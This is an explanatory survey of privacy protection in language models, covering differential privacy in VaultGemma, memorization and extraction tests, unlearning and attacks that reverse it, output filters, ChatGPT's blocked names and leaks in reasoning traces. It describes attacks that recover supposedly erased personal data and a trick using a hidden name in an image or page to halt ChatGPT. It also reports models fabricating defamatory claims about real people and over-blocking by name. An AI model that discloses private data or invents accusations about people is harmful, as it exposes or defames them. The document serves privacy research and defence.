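The sudden rise between five and eight copies is easier to understand in bits, where one bit is the unpredictability of a coin toss. Seven random digits hold about 23.3 bits. At an ε of 2, each copy can leak up to 2.9 bits, so eight copies can leak up to 23.1 bits, nearly all of the sequence. Deduplication therefore helps a DP model much more than its effect on ordinary memorization would suggest.

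These figures are upper limits on the leak rate, not predictions of it. Che and colleagues show that no better general limit exists by constructing an algorithm that reaches it. Their algorithm satisfies DP and publishes a list of candidate secrets that includes the real one more often than chance would, but nobody trains a language model that way. In practice, a model can leak far less than the limit allows. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned their four models with DP at an ε of 5, a weaker setting at which the limit for a seven-digit number passes 99% at four copies. They recovered none of the addresses or numbers in 9,600 attempts, even for those with 50 copies, and drawing ten random answers for each one also recovered none. Stronger attacks might do better, but a developer who reads 88% as a forecast will greatly overestimate the leak.

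The ceiling is less reassuring for secrets that are easy to guess. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of guessing someone's diagnosis unaided, the ceiling for a single record at an ε of 2 is 74%. The guarantee is also weaker against membership inference, because the attacker only has to choose between yes and no. If an attacker starts with even odds that a man's file was in the HIV clinic's collection, they could, at worst, be right 88% of the time after examining the model. A DP guarantee that is excellent for phone numbers and passwords can be rather weak for yes-or-no facts about people, unless the developer chooses a much smaller ε.

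### What counts as one record

An ε means little until the developer defines the unit of privacy, which can be a text sequence, a document, or everything one person contributed. VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may contain part of a long document or several short ones.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's blog post announcing VaultGemma, write that in practice, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. This is a fair summary for facts that are hard to guess.

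The piano teacher's sequences are harder to count than her pages because Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues drew more heavily on some sources than on others. A single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. They treated each repeat as a separate record, so a listing on one page could become seven records, which would raise the ceiling from 7 in 10 million to 12%. For the eight-page version of the listing, the ceiling is 88% even if each page enters only once.

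A guarantee that covered all of a person's data would solve this, and Sinha and McKenna accept that it would be better where the developer can match data to users. A company training on its own customers' chats can do that. A web page rarely has such a clear owner, and it often describes someone other than its author. Directory companies published seven of the teacher's eight listings, and limiting what each website contributes would still leave her number in eight records. To protect all of them together, the developer would have to find every sequence that mentions her, which is the detection problem that DP was supposed to avoid.

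The choice of unit also determines how many records the developer can train on. DP training needs a huge number of records to outweigh the noise it adds. Dividing the web into sequences gives nearly 13 billion, more than the number of people alive.

### Tests of VaultGemma

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues ran the standard fifty-token test on VaultGemma with about a million training samples, spread evenly across their sources. They detected no memorization, even when they counted outputs with up to 10% of the text wrong as memorized. If the samples were independent, the true memorization rate is probably below about three in a million. Every earlier Gemma model showed some memorization on this test, so the test can detect it.

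Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, got a very different result by choosing their passages differently. They took 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, an open text collection, and whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. They excluded continuations that merely repeated themselves or copied the prompt.

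| Model | Weights | Exact recovery, one try | Up to 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five tries per passage, exact recovery rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. In one case, VaultGemma reproduced the second half of a cryptographic hash, which no model could do from general knowledge of language.

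Both results are consistent with the guarantee. A passage drawn uniformly from the training set usually occurs only once or a few times, and the ceiling for such passages is very low. Diwan and colleagues looked only at passages that occur at least five times in one collection. These passages probably occur more often on the web as a whole, and Google's sampling could repeat each occurrence. At that level of repetition, the guarantee provides almost no formal protection. VaultGemma's tiny δ hardly changes the ceilings for up to eight copies, but it also compounds with repetition. Under the stated ε and δ, the formula gives a ceiling above 90% for any text in 13 or more sequences, however hard the text is to guess. Two documents containing the same text would exceed 13 sequences if each entered the mixture seven times. A finer analysis of the noise would probably give a lower ceiling, but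 the guarantee does not rule out a recovery rate of 7.6%.

It is less clear how much DP contributes to the difference between VaultGemma and the other models. Gemma 2 2B trained on a similar mixture but has twice as many weights, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is similar in size to VaultGemma but trained on different data. Diwan and colleagues also didn't test passages the models had never seen for comparison, so some of the 7.6% may be predictable rather than memorized text. The safest conclusion is that DP at this ε gives strong protection to rare text and only modest protection to text repeated many times.

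Diwan and colleagues also tested directly for contact details. They sent VaultGemma 200 prompts, such as "Email address of {name} is" with a common first name filled in, and searched the web for the details it returned. In two cases, the details belonged to real people. One answer named a London council employee and gave a working email address and a phone number, though the researchers confirmed only the number's country code.

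This does not prove memorization, as the researchers acknowledge. They had no access to the training data and did not measure how often plausible invented details match a real person by chance, which matters because many organizations build email addresses from staff names in a predictable way. Their six templates and ten first names make only 60 different prompts, and they always took the model's most probable answer, so the 200 queries could produce at most 60 different outputs. Even if VaultGemma memorized the details, a council employee's contact information may well appear on many pages, in which case the guarantee offers little protection.

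### The cost in computing power and knowledge

Training with DP takes far more computation to reach a given model quality. VaultGemma's batches add up to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight. Without DP, the usual rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation is about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, the same computation would have trained a model with about 50 billion weights without DP.

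McKenna and colleagues studied this trade-off by training models of six sizes, up to 778 million weights, with 18 levels of noise. They found that the best model for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller with DP than without. The gap grows with scale. At 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model has about 100 million weights with DP and 10 billion without. More computation also stops helping after a while. With 100 million records and an ε of 1, quality levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights, and only more records or a weaker guarantee will improve it further.

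Weakening the privacy guarantee restores model quality only slowly. McKenna and colleagues found that training at an ε of 1,000 still resembled training at an ε of 1 more than it resembled ordinary training. An ε that large gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, though they cite earlier work in which even larger values protected against attempts to reconstruct training data. They estimate that training a model with a billion weights well would require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma reached the same size with a stricter ε by protecting individual sequences rather than all of a person's data.

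Memory is a further obstacle, because the software needs the length of every record's gradient to clip it, and the memory required grows with the width of the model and the length of the text. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and Gupta, 2026) replaces the exact length with a random estimate and adjusts the privacy accounting to match. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B this way took much less memory and gave similar quality. Google instead shortened VaultGemma's sequences to 1,024 tokens, which also limits how much text the model can read at once.

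Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues measured VaultGemma's performance after these compromises by comparing its benchmark scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of similar size trained without DP, and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
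| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years before its release. That seems about right, although GPT-2 scores higher on three of the six tests used for both models. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma does little better than random guessing among four answers. Some of the performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's older design, which follows Gemma 2.

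The largest gap is in general knowledge, because DP suppresses a fact that appears in only one sequence, whether it is a private person's phone number or the birthplace of a minor composer. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with about 50% for Gemma 3 1B and for Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training data. The figure for GPT-2 XL was 39.1%, even though that model was finished before any of the Wikipedia articles existed.

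Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how often a fact must recur before a DP model learns it. At an ε of 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Their dataset was tiny, so the noise had a much larger effect than it did for VaultGemma, and the exact thresholds probably don't apply to larger datasets. The researchers found that DP spreads probability over more possible next words, and that the models tended to output something false when they had not learned a fact.

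### Private fine-tuning

Because pretraining with DP is so demanding, many developers use DP only to fine-tune an ordinary model. For example, a hospital could adapt an existing model to its patient notes. This takes less computation than pretraining with DP, and the model has already learned grammar and common facts, but quality still suffers. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B.

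The main objection is that this protects only the patients. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that the original model may already have memorized personal data from the web, which DP fine-tuning does not erase. They add that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. The risk is greatest for open-weight models. Defenders of private fine-tuning can answer that clinical notes are far more sensitive than most web pages, and that the hospital did not choose the web data. This is a good reason for the hospital to use DP, but it does not protect the piano teacher. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) correctly describes the scope as protecting "specific fine-tuning datasets" from extraction.

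Conversely, DP pretraining does not protect data that a customer later adds without DP. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, they recovered 45.8% of the addresses and numbers that appeared 50 times.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* objects that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while outsiders see only the answers of a hosted model. A company that hosts its model therefore accepts the drawbacks of more protection than it needs. This objection is reasonable as long as the weights stay private. It does not apply to open-weight models, and a company whose weights are later published or stolen cannot add the protection afterwards.

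For now, few developers seem willing to pretrain models with DP. Google described VaultGemma in its model card as the largest and best-performing open model of its kind at the time of release. More than a year later, Ramesh et al. and Noor et al. still used it as their example of a DP-pretrained model, and neither mentioned a larger one. Google has kept developing the software behind VaultGemma, and in a June 2026 talk Sinha presented it as a tool for companies that want to fine-tune models on their own data.

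## Removing personal data from a trained model: unlearning

Curation and differential privacy come before or during training, so neither helps someone who discovers a leak afterwards. Suppose the piano teacher learns that a model released last year gives out her phone number, and she asks the developer to remove it. EU law gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. The developer could delete her listing from the training data and retrain the model, but retraining a large model can take months. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a study in which Google received about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results, 84% of them from private individuals. A developer that received even a small fraction of that number could not retrain its model for each request.

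Unlearning alters the finished model, which is cheaper than retraining it without the data. The person who complains identifies the data, so the developer doesn't need a tool to find it among billions of pages. Because the change is in the weights, every copy made afterward includes it, but copies that people have already downloaded do not.

### The retrained model as the standard

The aim of unlearning is a model that behaves as if the developer had trained it from scratch without certain data, known as the forget set. Before unlearning, the real ending of the piano teacher's number may be near the top of an attacker's ranked list. In a retrained model it would have no special position, so unlearning succeeds only if the real ending has an unremarkable rank. Many of the failures described below come from confusing this goal with pushing the ending as far down the list as possible.

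Researchers can rarely retrain a large model for comparison, so most fine-tune a small model on invented or public records, make it unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned without those records. The evidence therefore mostly concerns facts that a model learned recently and thoroughly, not a phone number that appeared a few times in its pretraining data.

Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for it before they train the model. In a design called SISA, they split the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model that used the deleted record. This gives exact removal, but it doesn't help with a model already trained without SISA, and a combination of models each trained on a fraction of the text would probably write much worse than one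 model trained on all of it.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model to do badly on the forget set and to behave as before on a sample of other data, the retain set. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the general form. The software adjusts the weights to maximize

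average of ℓ(z) over the forget set + λ × average of R(z) over the retain set

Here z is a piece of text, and ℓ is usually the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. R is high when the model still behaves normally, and λ sets the weight given to R.

Gradient ascent, the simplest version, sets λ to zero and runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make each token in the forget set less probable. One variant adds ordinary training on the retain set. Another, GA+KL, penalizes any change in the model's predictions on that set. In all three, the loss on the forget set has no maximum, so training can always increase it by making the phone number even less probable, and the model may start to produce gibberish.

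Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces ℓ with a function that levels off. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, the function is

ℓ = −(2/γ) × log(1 + r^γ)

where γ is a constant the developer chooses. This can never exceed zero, and it approaches zero as r does. The pressure to lower the text's probability is proportional to 2r^γ / (1 + r^γ), which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With γ at 0.1, a common setting, the pressure has dropped to 18% of its original strength by the time the probability has fallen by a factor of ten billion. The method therefore does less damage to the rest of the model, and it is less likely to push the right answer conspicuously far down.

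A further method, preference optimization, trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with a refusal such as "I don't know".

Some techniques described as unlearning do not change the model's weights. A developer can add hidden instructions to each prompt, or run a second model trained on the forget set and subtract its token scores from the main model's when choosing each token. The personal data is still in the weights, so for privacy purposes these techniques belong with output filters.

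### Recovering answers from the bottom of the ranking

To test whether changing the weights works better, Hu and colleagues invented 400 people by combining 20 first names with 20 surnames. They gave each person a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, until both answered every question about these details correctly. They then used five methods to unlearn one kind of detail at a time. They did this for 20 people when the detail was a birth year or blood type, and for five people when it was a postcode or insurance number.

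After GA+KL, the 7-billion-weight model appeared to have forgotten the postcodes completely. When asked for one of them, N5J2E7, it produced "7766667888". Hu and colleagues then gave it the question and the start of the answer, and allowed only characters that fit the postcode format of alternating letters and digits. At each position they chose the character the model considered *least* likely, which gave N5J2E7. Across the forget set, this method recovered nearly 97% of the postcode characters, with about four errors in 120 characters (five postcodes, each requested in four ways).

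The trick works because unlearning lowered the probability of the right characters without targeting the wrong ones. This moved the right answer from the top of the ranking to the bottom, where it is just as easy to find. When Hu and colleagues tried the same trick on a model fine-tuned without the forget set, it did no better than chance. In the phone number example, someone with the weights would call the least likely numbers first.

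Preference optimization failed because it taught the model to refuse but hardly changed how it ranked the possible answers. When the researchers allowed only characters that fit the answer's format, the most probable answer was usually right. The error score for birth years fell from 82% to 3%.

NPO resisted best. Its error score for birth years, measured as a share of 20 years, was 55%. A random guess from the range of years in the dataset would score about 49%, and a model that had never seen the data should score close to that. Hu and colleagues treat the 55% as incomplete forgetting, but the other methods scored higher partly because they produced gibberish. NPO did leave some trace of the data, since the closest of the model's most probable postcodes was nearer to the truth than the closest in an equally long list of random postcodes.

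Earlier research had found that unlearned knowledge can return when the weights are stored at lower numerical precision, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. Hu and colleagues found that this barely restores private details. Reducing the weights to four bits each left gradient ascent's error scores unchanged, at 100% for birth years and 87% for insurance numbers. After GA+KL, choosing the least likely digits recovered most of the insurance numbers at full precision but few at four bits. Findings about general knowledge may not carry over to private details, which are largely independent of one another, so that one person's insurance number can't be worked out from another's.

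These experiments used very small forget sets, and the attacker knew whose details the developer had removed and by which method. An outsider would know less, but could try both ends of the ranking. The attacks used only the model's probabilities, so stronger attacks may exist.

### Shallow forgetting and relearning

An attacker with the weights can also train the model further. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails, then tested 19 unlearning methods on it. They applied each method to a fifth of the details, then attacked the model in three ways: asking for a detail directly, putting worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on 50 examples before asking.

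| Share of the unlearned details recovered | Direct question | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning on 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Retrained without the private data | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| Training to prefer a refusal (DPO) | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| "I don't know" as the new answer | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
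| RMU, which scrambles internal activity | 0% | 0% | 18.3% |

Gradient ascent and NPO look excellent in the first two columns, but more than half of the details come back after a small amount of fine-tuning. The fair baseline is the retrained model's 13.1% rather than zero, because many work addresses can be guessed from a person's name and Llama may have seen the Enron archive in its original training. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because gradient ascent and RMU received ten passes of fine-tuning and the retrained model only three. NPO also received three, so the number of passes doesn't explain its gap of more than 40 percentage points.

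Chen and colleagues call this shallow forgetting. They compared each layer's activity before and after unlearning. With NPO, similarity stayed above 0.98, where 1 means no change, until layer 24 of 28. The method had mostly changed the last steps, which turn internal activity into words, and fine-tuning could easily reverse this. RMU changed the middle layers much more and was harder to reverse, but the model's score on questions about the news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4.

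An attacker gains little by reteaching a model forgotten text they already have, but doing so may also restore records they don't have. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports this effect for hazardous technical knowledge, where fine-tuning on forgotten biology material also revived forgotten cybersecurity material, while fine-tuning on unrelated text did not. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), attacks that used the forgotten examples themselves were much stronger than attacks with substitutes, but every unlearning method failed after enough training passes. The useful measure of unlearning is therefore how much data and computation an attacker needs to reverse it. For an old phone number, making recovery require enough of both may be adequate protection.

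PrivUn also shows that unlearning is imprecise. Details outside the chosen fifth became about as hard to recover as those inside it. This effect did not depend on who had written to whom, but was strongest for details that pushed the weights in similar directions during training, with a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent. The spillover can protect people who never asked for it, but it isn't reliable. At least one well-connected person's address became more probable after unlearning, much as deleting some people's emails exposed others' in the experiments by Borkar and colleagues.

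### Comparing the model before and after

Unlearning creates a second version of the model, and an attacker who compares the two versions may be able to tell what the developer removed. This matters most for open-weight models, because people keep old copies. Companies also often store earlier versions for audits or in case an update goes wrong.

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack for someone who has the model's weights from before and after unlearning but knows nothing about the removed text. The first layer of a language model stores a list of numbers for each token. Unlearning changes the lists for the tokens it processes, so the attacker can compare the two versions to get a short vocabulary. The attack then builds sentences from that vocabulary one token at a time, keeping those that are probable under the old model but much less probable under the new one.

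With Llama 2 7B and a set of facts about fictional authors, the attack fully reconstructed 90% to 96% of the removed samples, depending on which of six unlearning methods the researchers used. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, the range was 68% to 79%. The owner of the old version could already try to extract text from it directly, but would not know which text to look for. Unlearning reveals which text somebody wanted to hide. A developer could probably make that text harder to identify by combining deletions with a large ordinary update, although the experiments did not test this.

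Unlearning can also cost the people who remain in the training data some privacy. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who can only query the model's old and new versions and see the probabilities they return. Most of the models tested classify images. The unlearning was exact, because the models were retrained without the removed images. A standard membership inference attack then correctly identified more of the remaining images as training data than before, by 7 to 11 percentage points across four datasets. That increase alone could mean only that the attack labelled more images as training data, whether or not they were. The paper's own attack provides better evidence. It compares the two versions to sort images into removed, retained and never used, and it sorted between 59% and 92.5% of images correctly after retraining,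 depending on the dataset.

This result complicates the case for unlearning because it applies even when the method meets the standard perfectly. The retrained model may be the right target for the person whose data is removed, but reaching it does not guarantee that everyone else is as safe as before. The size of the effect in models that write text is uncertain, since the language experiments used small classification datasets.

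### Newer methods and whether they withstand an attacker with the weights

Defenders of unlearning can reply that gradient ascent is a crude early method and that better ones exist. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) presents SANI, which first resets a random half of the neurons in the model's last layer. It then repairs the model by training it further on the original data, without training it to predict blacklisted terms. This does not push the right answers to the bottom of the ranking, so it should avoid the failure that Hu and colleagues exploited.

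Boutet and Magnana tested SANI on BERT, which fills in missing words, and on the smallest GPT-2. Both models date from before 2020 and have fewer than 130 million weights. When SANI was used to remove 380 confidential terms from BERT, the number of times the model produced any of them fell from 470,000 to 60,000 after one pass of repair and to 30,000 after two. The drop was largest for the terms that were most common in training, while the rarest terms appeared slightly more often than before. This is bad for privacy because a private person's details are usually rare.

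The SANI paper counted only what the models produced. It did not fine-tune the sanitized models to see whether the terms came back, or otherwise test an attacker who holds the weights. Yet SANI is partly meant to let hospitals share models with each other, which means handing over the weights. This may be risky, because PrivUn found that private details survive in the layers before the last, and SANI resets only the last one.

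Whiteout is a more recent method with a more demanding evaluation. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer needs to break only the link between a person and a detail. The method fine-tunes the model on about ten examples that link the person to one plausible false value, such as an address that doesn't exist, until the true value is no more probable than the remaining wrong answers. This is close to what retraining would achieve for the true value.

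Whiteout was tested on six open models with 3 to 20 billion weights and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Some attackers had the weights and knew about the defence. They tried reducing numerical precision, relearning, and erasing the false value, but none of these attacks undid the protection. This is the best result so far against an attacker who holds the weights, but it covers only birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. The method also makes the model state a falsehood confidently, and anyone who can get a false request approved could use it to plant misinformation. Its success is somewhat surprising, because overwriting did badly in PrivUn. After Chen and colleagues retrained the model on randomly swapped details, direct questions recovered up to 40.7% of the real ones, compared with 14.5% before. Whiteout may do better because it uses a single consistent false value. The *TRACE* experiments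 did not include any method of this kind.

Other researchers have tried to make forgetting harder to reverse. Chen and colleagues steered the model's later layers back towards their state before it had seen the private data. This reduced recovery after fine-tuning to between 30% and 34% without RMU's damage to the model, but the rate was still more than twice that of the retrained model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the fragility to methods that mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which fine-tuning easily restores. Its alternative targets weaker patterns and resists relearning better, but the tests did not use personal data. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also relearns more slowly than gradient ascent or NPO but still falls short of retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports almost perfect forgetting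 on a standard benchmark, but a substantial part of it was lost after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data.

A drop in the probability a model assigns to a private detail is weak evidence that an unlearning method has found the right part of the model to change. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a technique that uses a separate tool to split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, then suppresses the feature that seems to carry personal data. In 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail, the probability of the real detail fell enough to look like success. But in many cases a random disturbance of the same size worked about as well or better. Only one combination passed when the detail also had to fall in the model's ranking and the chosen feature had to clearly outperform a random one.

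### Finding what to erase for one person

All these methods start from a list of what to forget. Someone who wants a page removed from a search engine's results can give its address, but there is no equivalent address for information in a language model. The person may have seen one answer that revealed something about them and not know what else the model would reveal. The developer can search the training data for a name, but many people share names, and some passages describe a person without naming them.

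Asking a model about a person is also not enough to establish that it has memorized their data. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, with ten wordings for each type of detail. It always gave a precise birthday, and it gave a consistent email address and home address in more than half of cases. But a consistent answer can still be invented, in which case the model contains no real address to remove.

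Staufer's test, WikiMem, compares probabilities instead of relying on the model's answers. It takes a statement such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist" and substitutes 100 other professions. The score for each profession depends on how much more probable it is after the person's real name than after scrambled versions, such as "Enaj Doe". This corrects for what a model might infer from the sound of a name. If the true profession scores highest, the test counts the fact as memorized for that wording.

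Staufer applied the test to 15 models and 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database, with 11 wordings for each of five facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate across wordings was 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. If one successful wording is enough, the rate for well-known people exceeds 80% for every type of fact. How much a developer has to erase depends on which measure is used. Counting a single success seems more appropriate for privacy, because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work.

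The piano teacher would be a relatively easy case. She knows her number, and the developer can check whether its probability stands out among other possible endings. But she has to give the developer the number she wants it to forget, and the developer must verify that the request is hers. Whiteout leaves this step to an outside body. The test also finds only facts that someone thinks to check. Even the lesser-known people in Staufer's sample have Wikidata entries with known answers, but most people who might ask for erasure have no such entry. The baker's eldest son could report the sentence about the clinic if he knew of it, but he could not list every other passage from which the model might have learned the same thing.

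## Blocking personal data at the output

A company that hosts a chatbot can use an output filter to stop a phone number from reaching users, even though the number remains in the model's weights. If a piano teacher complains that the chatbot gives out her number, the company can add it to a blocklist the same day without retraining the model. If the complaint turns out to be false, the company can remove the number just as easily.

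Filters also work regardless of where the personal data came from. Curation, differential privacy and unlearning don't stop a chatbot from giving out a number that it finds through a web search or makes up. A block on the Israeli developer's number would have stopped Gemini from giving it out, whatever its source.

### The kinds of filter and where they sit

Unlike the other methods, refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests, such as one for a private person's home address. The model can take context into account, refusing to give the address of a private house but still giving a restaurant's. But experiments by Hu and colleagues showed that refusal training changes what the model writes more than what it has memorized.

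The other methods filter the output without changing the model. Exact-match blocking compares the output with the training set. Detectors look for text that resembles personal data, using the same patterns and classifiers that developers use to scrub training sets. A judge is a second language model that checks whether the first one's output discloses something private. A name block stops any answer that contains a particular person's name.

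*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish models with a filtering program called Guard, which sits between the user and the model and checks both requests and answers. A detector replaces names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national ID numbers with markers. Guard also applies word lists and classifiers for harmful content. If an answer breaks a rule, Guard can send it back to the model to be rewritten and then check the new version. Operators can add rules without taking the service offline. Kocoń and colleagues write that the detector guarantees compliance with the GDPR, but they report accuracy figures only for harmful content. It is also disputed whether filters change a system's legal status at all.

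Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes filtering harder. In this mode, Guard checks each sentence before the user sees it. If the third sentence breaks a rule, Guard stops the answer, but the user has already read the first two. Checking the whole answer before displaying any of it avoids this but delays the response. This check can also catch a disclosure spread over several sentences, such as a name in one and a diagnosis in another.

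A detector cannot easily distinguish the piano teacher's number from a pharmacy's. If it blocks every phone number, nobody can use the chatbot to look up a pharmacy's number. If it allows numbers that look like business listings, it will probably allow the teacher's too, because she advertises lessons.

### Exact matching and altered copies

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was an early product with an exact-match filter. Users could choose to block suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code. A filter like this would not block a phone number, which is far shorter.

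Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a much stricter filter to find out how much exact matching could achieve. Whenever the model chose a token that would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data, the software made it choose a different one. The software looked up each run in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a match by mistake but never misses a run stored in it. For an 800-gigabyte training set, the table took up 40.5 gigabytes when it included every run and 1.6 gigabytes when it included only repeated runs.

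The filter stopped all verbatim copying of the stored runs, but altered copies still got through. When the filter forced the models to change an occasional token, they produced nearly identical text with a different spelling, punctuation mark or synonym. Many of these near-copies were lists of numbers. Copilot's filter also let through memorized code with changed capitalization, spacing or variable names. When Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies as well as exact ones, they measured up to twice as much memorization, although they caution that their similarity score may include some text that a person would not consider copied.

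This weakness comes from exact matching, not from the age of these models. The sentence about the baker's eldest son reveals just as much with one word changed. A phone number with a wrong digit no longer reaches the piano teacher, but the right digits still do if the spacing changes. A blocklist can handle spacing by comparing only the digits, but it needs another rule for spelled-out numbers.

The smaller table also leaves out rare text. In their main experiments, Ippolito and colleagues stored only runs of text that occurred at least ten times in the training data. That table would have left out the teacher's listing even in the version where it appeared on eight pages.

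An exact-match filter can reveal what is in the training set. If the system cannot output a particular string, an attacker can infer that the string is probably in the data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports almost perfect membership inference with this attack, which the researchers could extend to recover private cryptographic keys from a model's training set. A detector that blocks every phone number, real or invented, does not have this problem.

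### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. They pooled their tests and found five more such names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the errors to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. 404 Media reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also produced the error, which suggests that the filter checked the model's output and not just the user's words.

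Blocking personal data at the output probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had actually exposed misconduct by others. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. ChatGPT had also output a false story about a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, an American law professor. Neither man's complaint concerned memorized data, so deduplication and unlearning would not have been obvious remedies.

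OpenAI did not explain the full list. It said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block about a week after users began asking about it. Mind Matters, relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". According to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, users speculated that Mayer's block followed a GDPR request, but OpenAI did not confirm this. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* presents the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats.

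The blocks also affected everyone who shared one of the names. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The blocks could also be misused. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with the name in barely legible lettering would end a chat without the user knowing why. A website owner could add a blocked name to a page to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

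A block can also harm the person it is supposed to protect. Turley had not sued OpenAI and said the company never contacted him. He complained in a column that ChatGPT had defamed him and then deleted him. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of a conservative media group, found that ChatGPT still would not discuss him in April 2025.

Blocking the teacher's phone number would do much less damage than blocking her name, because hardly anyone else has a reason to want that number. ChatGPT could still discuss her and anyone who shares her name. A false accusation is harder to block because a model can word it in countless ways, which may be why OpenAI resorted to blocking names. But a blocklist of phone numbers needs careful protection, because it is itself a collection of details people want to keep private.

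### Leaks in reasoning traces and the errors of judge models

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services display or store this text. A filter that checks only the final answer misses any personal data in the reasoning.

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put synthetic personal details into prompts and asked six models about them. They ran 100 tests for each of eleven types of detail and counted a leak whenever a model repeated the detail in its reasoning or answer. On average, the models leaked the detail in 52.3% of tests when asked directly and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step. Llama 3.3's leak rate for US Social Security numbers rose from 4% to 100%.

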